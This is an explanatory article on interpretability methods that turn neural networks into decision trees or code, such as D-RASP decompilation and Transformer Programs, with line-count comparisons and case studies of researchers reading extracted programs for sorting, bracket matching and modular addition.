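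The conversion works because each neuron in such a network is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes on a weighted sum. Once it is settled which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Consider a network with inputs x and y and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = 2h₁ − h₂

The tree first tests whether x − y is positive and then whether x + y − 1 is positive. It has four leaves:

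| x − y positive? | x + y − 1 positive? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x − 3y + 1 |
| Yes | No | 2x − 2y |
| No | Yes | 1 − x − y |
| No | No | 0 |

This tree is easy to read because the network is tiny. Each additional neuron can double the number of paths, so ten neurons allow up to 1,024 leaves and 100 neurons up to about 10³⁰, although many combinations can't occur in practice. Small decision trees are easy to follow because their paths are short and each node typically tests one feature, such as whether a patient is over 60. In the trees described in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), paths can be long, a node can test a weighted sum of many features, and each leaf contains a linear equation. For a network that takes 28-by-28-pixel images as input, a single test can involve 784 coefficients.

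Theorists have also translated transformers into formulas of mathematical logic. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, point out that these translations usually produce a separate formula for each coordinate of the residual stream. The formulas are therefore as hard to interpret as the coordinates.

### D-RASP: an exact program for an ordinary transformer

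Huang and colleagues designed a translation that avoids this problem. It converts transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). These transformers can be trained in the standard way, without the constraints of a Transformer Program.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which encode each token and its position. Its operations resemble those of RASP, but use real numbers instead of yes-or-no choices. `select` scores every pair of positions using a query variable, a key variable and a table of numbers. `aggregate` adds several sets of scores, applies softmax and averages a variable with the resulting weights. An element-wise operation can apply any function at each position separately, and `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible answers. The program includes every table and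 function these operations use.

Huang and colleagues proved that every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, provided that its layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by a measure of its spread. The spread depends on the whole vector, so the vector's parts can't be treated separately. The theorem assumes that multiplying by a fixed number instead of dividing by the spread would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, which is at best approximately true of an ordinary trained network. The exact guarantee therefore usually applies to an altered network, just as the guarantee for Transformer Programs applies to the discretised network.

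The proof splits each attention head's calculation into pieces with recognisable inputs. At the start, the residual stream at position i is E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ encode the token and position, and E and P are learned tables. An attention head scores the pair of positions i and j by multiplying their two streams through a further table M:

(E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ M (E·tⱼ + P·pⱼ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with a table that no longer refers to the network's arbitrary coordinates. The table for the token–token term, EᵀME, has a row and a column for each token, and each entry is the score one token gives another.

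For a transformer with one layer, one head and one feed-forward block, the program has 13 lines:

| Lines | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | `select` | Scores for the four combinations of token and position |
| 5–6 | `aggregate` | A weighted average of the tokens and one of the positions |
| 7 | Element-wise | Output of the feed-forward block, which reads both inputs and both averages |
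| 8–12 | `project` | Answer scores from each of the five variables |
| 13 | Softmax | The sum of these scores, converted into a prediction |

Line 7 calls the original feed-forward block as a function, with all its weights inside. The program is exact at this point only because it contains this unexplained piece of the network.

Depth becomes a problem in the next layer, where the stream is a sum of five variables instead of two. Multiplying out the brackets now gives 25 terms for each head. Each head also averages each of the five variables separately, and these averages become new variables for the layer after that, which has to score all their combinations. A variable in this kind of program stands for one path that information can take through the network, and the number of paths multiplies with every layer.

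Huang and colleagues report program lengths for a one-layer and a four-layer transformer, each with four heads per layer and trained to find the most frequent character in a string. In both translations, they also split the feed-forward blocks into separate operations for each variable. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the four heads increase it fivefold and the split blocks double the result. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. The one-layer transformer becomes a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer transformer becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. Of these, 16 million are `select` operations in the last layer, where each of the four heads scores every pair of 2,000 variables.

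GPT-2 itself is far beyond this. Its smallest version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Huang and colleagues' formula for program length gives about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lines for a network of that shape, even without splitting the feed-forward blocks.

The line count also understates how much there is to read, because each `select` line comes with its own table. If the network accepts inputs of up to 150 tokens, a table of position–position scores has at least 22,500 entries.

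Both networks do the simple job of finding the most frequent character, and both translations are exact under the theorem's assumption. A patient reader could probably work through the 56-line program, but nobody could read the one with 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "faithful translation alone does not yield interpretability". They then pruned both programs to three lines, but the pruned versions are no longer guaranteed to match the networks exactly. In their conference slides, they add that large language models as a whole probably can't be turned into short RASP programs.

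### What named, discrete variables add

Friedman and colleagues can accept all of this, because their claim doesn't depend on exactness alone. Under their constraints, the code also has named variables with few possible values, and each component reads at most three of them. None of the conversions of opaque networks has all these features.

Limiting what each head can read makes the code much smaller. An ordinary head responds to every pair of variables in the residual stream, so D-RASP has to list them all, while the switches in a Transformer Program allow each head only one pair. For a network with four layers, four heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks, a D-RASP translation would need 4 × (2² + 10² + 50² + 250²) = 260,416 `select` lines. A Transformer Program of the same shape has 16 predicates and 18 variables, and another four-head layer would add four of each.

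This reply is correct, but it means that the constraints are what make the parts readable. The exact conversion ensures that a reader who studies those parts is studying the network. A network with looser constraints can still be converted exactly. Friedman and colleagues, for example, discuss a more flexible kind of head that ranks all the possible key values and attends to the highest-ranked one present. It would still be straightforward to convert, but each branch would have to rank all the key values instead of naming one, so the program would be longer and harder to understand.

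Named, discrete variables help most with predicting the effect of an edit. In an ordinary transformer, every later component reads the whole residual stream, so any change can affect everything after it. In an extracted program, a reader can search for a variable's name and find every line that uses it. Because the variable has only a few values, the reader can check whether the edit changes what those lines do. If a later lookup table gives the same output for the old and new values, the effect stops there. The reader still has to add up the classifier weights to see whether the final answer changes.

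They help locate faults for similar reasons. A reader can print each variable for an input that the program gets wrong and look for the first value that seems mistaken, as with the wrong entry for position 2 in the a1b2b2a program. But the reader has to know what the variable should contain, which the code doesn't specify. This method also works less well if every variable has a sensible value and the error arises when the classifier combines them.

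The benefit for predicting outputs is smaller. A person can follow the program with pencil and paper up to the classifier, because each step is finding a match, counting or looking something up. These steps are less error-prone than multiplying decimals, but simulating a large program by hand still takes a long time.

Named variables do little to help a reader state the algorithm briefly, because the names don't describe a purpose and a discrete value such as 13 may have no meaning outside the tables that use it. The conversion also preserves whatever the network learned in training, including unnecessary steps and special cases that a person writing the program by hand would have left out. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes in two programs that rank tokens by frequency, each with 96 components, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either.

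## Counts of code length before and after exact rewriting

Many different Python programs compute the same function, so the same discretised network can be written as a long program or a short one. Friedman and colleagues shorten their extracted programs with automatic rules that never change the output, and report the number of lines before and after. Comparing the counts helps show how much of the length comes from clumsy printing and how much comes from what the network learned.

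### The rewriting rules

Merging the query values that share a key value saves many more lines in some heads than in others. A predicate over 16 positions takes 33 lines if every position has its own branch, with one line to open the function and two per position for the condition and return statement. In one bracket-matching program, a head with two branches takes 5 lines, while the head that copies the previous token still takes 31.

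Lookup tables shrink through the default output, and also when training sets both inputs of a feed-forward block to the same variable. In the double-histogram program, one block takes the same count as both inputs. A count over eight positions has nine possible values, so the full table has 81 pairs, but only the nine pairs with equal entries can occur, and the converter treats the block as having one input. Seven of the nine counts give the default output, 0, so the code lists only the counts 0 and 1.

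Deciding which branches no input can reach takes care. In the same program, the start marker has a count of 0 whenever the input has no padding, because the counting head matches the marker with the padding symbol. This case is easy to miss because the head matches each digit with itself, so every digit has a count of at least 1. The entry for 0 has to stay if the code is to match the network at every position.

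Replacing internal numbers with token names leaves the length almost unchanged, and the other rules only shorten individual functions. No rule removes an attention head or a feed-forward block, so the rewritten program computes the same variables as the original.

### Line counts for seven tasks

Friedman and colleagues counted the lines of their best program for each algorithmic task. In the table below, "components" means the total number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks across all layers.

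| Task | What the program must output | Components | Lines before | Lines after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The sequence backwards | 30 | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 6 | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | How many distinct tokens occur as often as each token | 18 | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | The tokens in order | 36 | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
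| Most frequent | The distinct tokens, from most to least frequent | 36 | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or can't | 30 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Dyck-2 | The same, with two types of bracket | 24 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The line counts include the basic library functions, and an automatic formatter limited lines to 88 characters. The counts presumably leave out the classifier weights, which are in a separate file. This omission is large for the Reverse program, whose classifier has about 1,400 weights, roughly two for every line of rewritten code. That estimate follows from the program's 20 variables with eight values each, 12 counts, and eight possible answers.

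The Reverse and Dyck-1 programs both have 30 components, but before rewriting, the Dyck-1 program is more than five times as long as the Reverse program. After rewriting, it is only 25% longer, so most of the original difference was repetition that simple rules could remove.

Some of that repetition probably came from large tables over sums of counts. At two lines per entry, the 24 predicates, the three tables over ordinary variables and three tables over simple counts would fill at most about 4,000 lines of the Dyck-1 program. A table that pairs a count (0 to 16) with a sum of counts (0 to 256) has 4,369 entries, so one or two of these could account for the remaining lines.

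The bracket tasks also leave much of each table unused. Their variables have 16 possible values because the inputs have up to 16 positions, but Dyck-1 has only two bracket symbols and Dyck-2 has four. One Dyck-2 table, indexed by the current and previous tokens, has room for 256 pairs, but the rewritten code lists 12.

The main text of the paper discusses a different Sort program from the one in the table. It has about 300 lines, excluding the classifier weights, and comes from a network with two layers and four heads per layer. It still sorts with more than 99% accuracy. In a separate experiment without counting heads, the best Sort network had 12 components and scored 99.99%, slightly better than the 99.83% of the 36-component program in the table. Friedman and colleagues chose their programs by accuracy on validation data, without considering length, so the table doesn't give the shortest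 program that training can find for a task.

### Reversing a sequence in three operations

The constraints allow a much shorter program for Reverse. Friedman and colleagues adapt a program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand, which uses three operations to find the length, subtract the current position from it, and copy the token at the resulting position. In the adapted version, the first head gets the length directly from the position of the end marker.

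Comparing three operations directly with 713 lines would be unfair, because the converter would need more than three lines to print this program. With k = 8, the first predicate needs one branch, since it matches every token to the end marker. The subtraction becomes a lookup table with seven branches and a default, and the second predicate needs eight branches. With the lines that call these functions, the program takes roughly 50 lines. The library functions add at most 160 more, because the whole Histogram program is no longer than that.

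At least 550 of the 713 lines belong to the learned program, compared with about 50 for the hand-written algorithm in the same format. Most of the remaining length comes from the solution that training found, and rewriting functions one at a time can't remove it. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that learned solutions may be quite different from the ones people write.

Other extraction methods can produce much shorter code on simple tasks. *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from an architecture called the Discrete Transformer, reports between 22 and 31 lines for one-layer networks on three tasks. Judging by their names, two of these tasks, `sum_last2` and `parity_last2`, need only the last two items of the input. The length still depends partly on the size of the network. The parity program has 25 lines with one attention head and one feed-forward unit, 28 with a second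 unit, and 31 with a second head instead of a second unit. These numbers can't be compared with the 713 lines for Reverse, because the tasks and the code formats are different.

### What makes the tables grow

If each variable can take k values, a two-input lookup table has k² entries, and a third input would multiply the number by k again. A predicate needs only k entries, as long as each query value has a single match. Richer attention rules would need more:

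| k | Predicate, one match per query value | Richer attention rule, at most | Lookup table, two inputs | Lookup table, three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

On the algorithmic tasks, k equals the maximum sequence length, so doubling the length quadruples every two-input table over ordinary variables. Friedman and colleagues used k = 32 for finding names in text and k = 64 for classifying sentences. At k = 64, a two-input table has 4,096 entries. Text also requires a table that gives each word's value for each input variable. The program for finding names has 10,000 words and four input variables, so this table has 40,000 entries. The line counts above include no such table, because the algorithmic tasks have tiny vocabularies.

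The column for richer attention rules covers the two alternatives that Friedman and colleagues considered. If a query value could match several key values, a head could implement "less than". With k = 8, this rule matches 28 pairs of values. A person would write it as the single comparison `key < query`, but a converter that only lists cases would have to print all 28 pairs. That may be partly why Friedman and colleagues found programs with such rules harder to understand.

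The other alternative, ranking the key values, adds work for the reader that a line count doesn't measure. Under the existing rule, if position 5 attends to position 2, then position 2 is the closest match. The ranking rule also requires that no other matching position has a higher-ranked key value, so to explain the choice, the reader has to know the ranking and check it against every other matching position.

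A more capable component can also make the whole program smaller. The best Histogram network with counting heads has six components and is always right, while the best one Friedman and colleagues found without them has 36 components and scores 83.20%. Counting heads make later lookup tables larger, because a sum has more possible values than a token, but for this task they save far more code than they add. For Sort, the network without counting heads was smaller, so no single set of components is likely to give the shortest code for every task.

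### Rewriting the head that copies the previous token

The rules merge cases, but they don't look for formulas. The toy program for a1b2b2a shows what a formula could save, and what someone must check before using it. Its first head copies the previous token, and Friedman and colleagues print its predicate in full:

| Query position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
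| Matching key position | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Positions 0 and 8 share a branch, as do positions 1 and 9, so the function has eight branches and 17 lines. Eight of the ten positions fit the formula "key = query − 1". The exceptions are query position 0, whose key is 7, and query position 9, whose key is 0.

Pairing position 0 with position 7 doesn't change the head's output on any input. The network for this task has a causal mask, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Position 0 therefore has no match and defaults to the first token, the start marker. The formula would pair position 0 with position −1, which also gives no match, so the head would copy the same marker. But the mask doesn't appear in the predicate, so someone who read only these 17 lines would conclude that position 0 copies a token from position 7.

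Position 9 is more difficult because the head's output does change there. The printed predicate copies the start marker, while the formula would copy the token at position 8. Whether this matters depends on the second head and the classifier, which read the variable later in the program.

The second head searches the first head's outputs for the current letter. In a properly formed input, letters and digits alternate, so position 8 holds a digit, which can't match a letter, and the second head gives the same result under both versions. But the code doesn't enforce the alternation. Suppose positions 8 and 9 both hold the letter a, which occurs nowhere earlier. With the printed predicate, the second head finds no match at position 9 and copies the start marker. With the formula, the first head's output at position 9 is a, so the second head matches position 9 with itself and copies a. A reader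 therefore has to know which inputs are possible to tell whether the two versions are equivalent for the second head.

The classifier also reads the first head's output directly. It has one row of weights for the start marker and one for each digit, so the formula would change the scores at position 9 even on a properly formed input. A changed answer there is unlikely, because the network answers correctly at position 7, where the first head does copy a digit. But the classifier also has separate weights for each position, so proving that the answer stays the same would require comparing the answers for at most 80 combinations: four letters, four digits at position 8, and five possible outputs of the second head.

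This leaves a choice of shorter versions, each with its own conditions:

| Version of the predicate | Lines | What must hold for the answers to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 17 | Nothing further |
| Formula with exceptions for positions 0 and 9 | 6 | Nothing further |
| Formula with an exception for position 9 | 4 | The causal mask |
| Formula alone | 2 | The causal mask, alternating letters and digits, and a check of the classifier weights |

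The six-line version already removes most of the code, and anyone can verify it by comparing ten cases. It also makes the two exceptions easier to see, since they are no longer mixed in with eight similar branches. The final step, from four lines to two, saves the least code and needs by far the longest argument.

In the Dyck-2 head that copies the previous token, every position fits the formula except position 0, which is matched to position 12. Friedman and colleagues mention a causal mask only for the toy task and treat attention in both directions as the default. If the Dyck-2 program has no mask, position 0 copies the token at position 12, and the argument that worked for the toy program fails. The copied token still doesn't affect the output of the table of 12 bracket pairs at position 0, because that position always holds the start marker and the table returns its default for any pair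 that includes the marker. Someone would still have to check every other component that uses the head's output, as well as the classifier.

### What a line count says about readability

A line count gives a rough limit on how much code there is to read, and it is a fair way to compare two versions of the same program in the same format. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Lai-Dang and colleagues counted active components of the code as "lines" for Adaptive Transformer Programs, while the line counts in the table of seven tasks depend on a formatter and include library functions.

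A program's length is also a poor measure of how well it does its job or how sensible its method is. The Sort and Most frequent programs have the same number of components and differ by only 31 lines after rewriting, yet Sort scores 99.83% and Most frequent scores 75.69%.

A shorter function is not always easier to explain. In Friedman and colleagues' program for classifying questions, one head's predicate has four branches and takes nine lines, about half the length of the toy program's first predicate. The shorter predicate divides the 16 values of a learned word variable into four groups and maps each group to a fixed position in the sentence. The longer one can be summarized as "copy the previous token", with two exceptions. To explain the shorter one, a reader would have to find out which words belong to each of the 16 values and then work out why seven of those values map to position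 1.

Some rewriting shortens the code by leaving more for the reader to work out. In the Dyck-2 table, the default output is 7, and the code doesn't list the pairs that produce it. To find them, a reader has to subtract the 12 listed pairs from the 16 possible pairs of brackets. The remaining four are those with two opening brackets side by side. The full table would have shown these four pairs explicitly, but with many useless entries. Token names, by contrast, plausibly help a reader but barely affect the count.

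Of the four tests of understanding, shorter functions help mainly with predicting the effect of an edit and tracing an error, because a reader can find the relevant branch faster in 713 lines than in 1,893. Simulating the program by hand takes about as many steps as before, because the Reverse program still computes the same 240 intermediate values. The algorithm also remains hard to state briefly as long as all 30 components contribute to the answer. A much shorter program would need fewer components, and removing one is exact only if someone shows that no answer depends on it. Huang and colleagues gave up this requirement when they pruned their D-RASP programs to a few lines.

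## Case studies: researchers reading extracted programs

Friedman and colleagues described what single heads and small groups of heads do in their longer programs, but didn't explain any of those programs from beginning to end.

### A program that sorts by rules of thumb

Friedman and colleagues looked most closely at the Sort program of about 300 lines, whose network has two layers with four heads each. Its inputs have up to eight tokens, including a start and an end marker, so it sorts at most six digits, each from 0 to 4. One head in the first layer uses the position as its query and the token as its key:

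| Position | 0 | 1 and 2 | 3 to 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit the head searches for | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The head copies the digit if the input contains it, and otherwise copies the start marker. When the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for the answer 1 at positions 1 and 2. When the head finds a 4, the classifier raises the score for 4 at positions 3 to 6.

This is a sensible heuristic, because small digits usually come early in a sorted list and large ones late, but it isn't a sorting algorithm. In the input 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the 1 belongs at the end, but the head favours 1 at positions 1 and 2. The program gets more than 99% of tokens right, so other components must usually outweigh errors like this one. Reading this head alone doesn't show whether they do so for this input.

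Friedman and colleagues summarise the head in two comments, describing it as searching for a 1 early in the sequence and a 4 late. The comments omit positions 0 and 7, which is probably harmless because neither position ever holds a digit to be sorted. However, a head in the second layer could still read what this one writes there.

They used the debugger in Visual Studio Code, a standard programming tool, to find a second piece of the program. They stepped through a test input, wrote comments beside the code, and identified a pair of heads, one in each layer, that together carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. The debugger shows the values for only one input at a time, so the general description had to come from reading the two predicates. That description covers what the pair moves, but not how this helps the program sort. In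 their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues concede that "computer code can still be difficult to understand" and offer the debugger as a remedy.

The code also makes it easy to survey many heads at once, because it lists the variables each head reads. Friedman and colleagues did this for three-layer programs trained on the algorithmic tasks. In the first layer, 83% of the matching heads copied tokens and the rest copied positions. In the third layer, 58% copied the output of an earlier head. The programs thus build on intermediate results, so many later heads cannot be understood on their own. Friedman and colleagues describe the solutions as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies.

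### Mismatched brackets

The clearest example of researchers interpreting several components together comes from Dyck-2, the task with two types of bracket. Friedman and colleagues found three components that together detect an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. The first head copies the previous token. A lookup table then takes the current and previous tokens and returns 13 for the pairs `(}` and `{)`. A head in the second layer searches for a 13 and copies it, so later positions also receive the error signal.

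For an input that begins `(}()`, the first two steps give:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | } | ( | ) |
| First head's output | start | ( | } | ( |
| Lookup table's output | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

At position 4, the second-layer head finds the 13 at position 2 and copies it. The classifier can then use the 13 as evidence that the sequence so far is invalid, even though the last two brackets match.

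The code has an exception at position 3, where the second-layer head searches for a 4 instead of a 13. In this example it finds no 4 and copies the start marker's value, 7. Another component has to supply the warning at that position, and the excerpt doesn't include such a component.

The reading also depends on the network having a causal mask, which the excerpt doesn't show. The mask ensures that the head passes warnings only to later positions. Without it, position 1 could copy the 13 from position 2 and receive a warning about a bracket that hasn't arrived yet. Lee and colleagues used such a mask when they trained programs for both bracket tasks, which makes Friedman and colleagues' reading plausible.

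Even with the mask, these components detect only mismatches between neighbouring brackets. In `({}}`, the last bracket should have closed the first one, but the pair `}}` doesn't produce a 13. The program scored 99.09%, so other parts presumably catch many such cases. A reader of this excerpt learns one way the program recognises an invalid sequence, but not how it tracks nested brackets.

### Places, organisations and questions

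For text, Friedman and colleagues worked backwards from the output of a program that finds names. The program often has to distinguish places from organisations, since "Liverpool", for example, can be a city or a football club. They ranked the classifier's features by how differently each one affects the scores for the two labels. Many of the top features describe the word itself, but some come from attention heads that use the surrounding words.

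One of these heads copies a learned variable from the previous word. If that variable is 3, the classifier raises the score for a place. The words with this value include "at" and "In", so the head seems to capture that place names often follow prepositions. But "Saturday" and "match" have the same value, so a name after "Saturday" gets the same increase in its "place" score as a name after "at". Because the code lists the words that share a value, a reader can see that the summary about prepositions is imprecise.

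The context seems to help. The program scored 76.1 on F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of names it finds. A baseline that gives each word its most common label scored 66.2, and a standard transformer scored 70.5.

Friedman and colleagues also explained a single prediction by the program that sorts questions by type. The question begins "how many people" and asks for a number. The program treats most of its words as evidence for that answer, including "world", which would suggest a place on its own. One of the heads responsible for this copies a word variable from near the start of the question. The value it copies here covers question words such as "how" and "when", and nouns such as "year" and "date". So "world" counts as evidence for a number partly because of how the question begins. But the same value also covers "are", "for" and "there", and the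 program averages the results for all the words before choosing an answer. A complete explanation would have to go through every word and feature.

These readings fit Friedman and colleagues' conclusion that a larger program is a collection of readable feature functions, not a single algorithm. But a list of the functions doesn't explain why their scores add up to a particular total.

### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

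Lee and colleagues examined such a sum in October 2026, using the frequency-ranking task. The program must list each distinct token once, from most to least frequent, and break ties by first appearance. Before any changes to the training data, their best network got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers.

Given the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the program should return [4, 3, 1], because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. It returns [4, 4, 1]. To explain the second 4, Lee and colleagues traced one counting head. At the first two answer positions, this head counts how many times 4 occurs in the input, and it correctly returns four at both. The classifier multiplies that count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the result to everything else. At the second position, the scores are:

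| Answer | All other contributions | Contribution from the count of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 15.894 | −8.584 | 7.310 |
| 4 (given) | 15.797 | −1.445 | 14.353 |

Without the count of 4s, the answer 3 scores 0.097 points higher than the answer 4. Each 4 in the input lowers the score for the answer 3 by about 2.15 points and the score for the answer 4 by only 0.36. Four 4s therefore change the difference by 7.139 points, and the answer 4 wins by about 7.04.

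The classifier uses the same weights at every position, and the head returns the same count at positions 1 and 2, so that count raises the score of 4 relative to 3 by 7.139 points at both. This helps at position 1, where 4 is the right answer, but hurts at position 2. The rest of the program raises the score of 3 relative to 4 by only a fraction of a point at position 2, which is too little to offset the 7.139.

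This explains why 4 outscores 3, but it doesn't show that the program would answer correctly without the count. The answer 1 also outscores 3, with a total of 10.887, and Lee and colleagues don't break down that score. They also note that later components may use the count, so subtracting its direct contribution isn't the same as removing the head from the program.

They then examined a program trained on different data. An earlier study of the errors had suggested that ties were a common cause, so they aimed to have at least three tokens share the highest count in 40% of the new examples. The new program returns [4, 1, 1] for the same input. The second position is still wrong, but it is now a 1 instead of a 4.

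Its counting head has the same name as the one in the first program, `num_attn_0_5`, but does something else. At positions where the input token is 3, it counts how many times 3 occurs in the input. The second token is 3, so at the second position the head correctly returns two:

| Answer | All other contributions | Contribution from the count of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 17.165 | −8.129 | 9.036 |
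| 1 (given) | 11.629 | 2.142 | 13.771 |

Here the rest of the program favours 3 over 1 by 5.536 points, but the count reverses that order. The count may depend on the arrangement of the input as well as its frequencies. If the input were [1, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4], the correct answer would still be [4, 3, 1], but the second position would hold a 4, so the head would use a different branch of its predicate.

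The share of complete answers that were right rose to 57.60%. Lee and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the ties alone, because the second network also had more training data, more values per variable and a different random starting point, and its test set contained more ties. Reading the code didn't lead to the improvement, since they analysed both programs only after changing the training.

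Both programs have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. The two tables show one component's contribution separately and combine everything else into one number per answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recover either ranking algorithm. They conclude that reading each component separately isn't enough to understand the program, because counts pass into later heads and lookup tables, and different inputs take different branches.

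A short ranking program may not exist within these constraints. Lee and colleagues wrote a ranking program by hand that counts each token, finds where it first appears, and looks up the answer in a table. The method is easy to state, but the table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of different tokens. With N = 8 and V = 6, the table has about 262,000 entries. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this is the smallest possible solution.

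### Who chose the code and who read it

In both studies, the researchers read programs they had trained themselves and chose which parts to print. Friedman and colleagues had a natural reason to choose heads that made sense, so their excerpts show that such heads exist, but not how common they are. Nobody drew heads at random from a program and counted how many a reader could explain.

Lee and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem, because they began with a wrong answer and published scores that others can check. But they still chose the input and the head. They checked the final claims themselves, but used generative AI tools to help analyse and interpret the results, so it's unclear how much of the code a person would have understood unaided.

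Neither study had a control group. A fair comparison would give some readers the extracted code and comparable readers an ordinary transformer of similar accuracy, with the same task and the same amount of time. The studies therefore show that people can learn something from the code, but not that they learn more or faster than they would from weights.

Two groups of students who tried to reproduce Friedman and colleagues' results provide some informal evidence from outsiders. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, went through the Sort program of about 300 lines and found its logic hard to understand. They also tried to analyse programs they had trained themselves, but couldn't follow the flow of information well enough to draw firm conclusions. They had hoped to use the code to check whether their networks had learned general algorithms, but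 left this to future work because the code was "still not very interpretable". They acknowledge that more experience with RASP might have helped.

In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues had an easier time with a one-layer program that moves every letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end. At each position, one head copies the next token, except at position 7, where it copies from position 1. The students found this close to how a person would do the task. But the rule for position 7 works only if the input fills all eight positions. For a shorter input such as "abcd", the last letter's position would copy padding instead of "a". The program scored 100%, so either the test inputs were all full length or another component handles the shorter ones. The students don't discuss this, and their account covers only two of the program's four heads.

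They had less success with a program that shortens "aaabcc" to "a3b1c2", which scored 0.79. They report that one head identifies repeated characters and another attends to transitions between characters, but they don't trace an example or explain the errors.

### Two algorithms found in ordinary weights

Before anyone extracted these programs, researchers had worked out how some small ordinary transformers do arithmetic, and they did it without converting the networks into code. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

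They found that the network treats numbers as rotations, like the hand of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, nine hours followed by five hours brings the hand to 2, which is 9 + 5 modulo 12. The network represents each input a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines the two inputs with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

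and gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network adds up the waves for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores considerably increased the network's loss, a measure of error, while removing everything except the five waves reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block with simple formulas didn't affect accuracy. The account is approximate, since the five waves explain only 95% of the variation in the scores. Working it out also took "significant amounts of manual effort".

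Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied ordinary addition of five-digit numbers in a one-layer network with three heads. The network writes the answer from left to right, so it can't begin with the units and pass carries along, as people do. To find the thousands digit, it combines three results:

| Column | What the head computes | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
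| Thousands | The last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | Whether the column produces a carry, adds up to 9, or neither | 3 |
| Tens | Whether the column produces a carry | 2 |

Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward block maps the 60 possible combinations to the right digit. They used this account to explain a rare failure. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry that has to pass through the tens and the hundreds, because each of these columns adds up to 9. The calculation for the thousands digit doesn't include the units, so it misses the carry and would be expected to output 0 instead of the correct 1. Quirke and Barez report that their analysis predicted this weakness and that experiments confirmed high error on such sums. The network does better on 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only one column.

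They didn't work out how the network computes the first two digits of the answer, and they hadn't confirmed the 60 combinations by experiment. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) later assigned a named sub-task to individual heads and feed-forward blocks in a network with more than one layer. Extracted programs lack names like these, which describe what each part is for.

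### Would code have revealed these algorithms sooner?

Nobody recorded how long the readings took, so there is no direct answer. Code would probably have helped little with modular addition. A Transformer Program can't add up waves, so a network trained under its constraints would have had to learn a different method. Two heads could bring both numbers to the same position, and a lookup table with 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries could return the answer. The resulting program would be easy to recognise as modular addition, but it wouldn't show how the ordinary network does it.

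An exact D-RASP translation of the ordinary network would not have been enough either. Such a translation is possible in principle, since the network has no layer normalisation, but it would leave the feed-forward block unexplained and the learned tables full of decimals. Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves. The transform works just as well on the original weights.

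Understanding a similar network, trained for modular multiplication, depended on choosing the right mathematics. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had found no simple pattern in its weights because they were using the Fourier transform suited to addition. A different transform showed that the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Copying the weights exactly into Python would not have made this pattern easier to see, because the numbers would have been the same.

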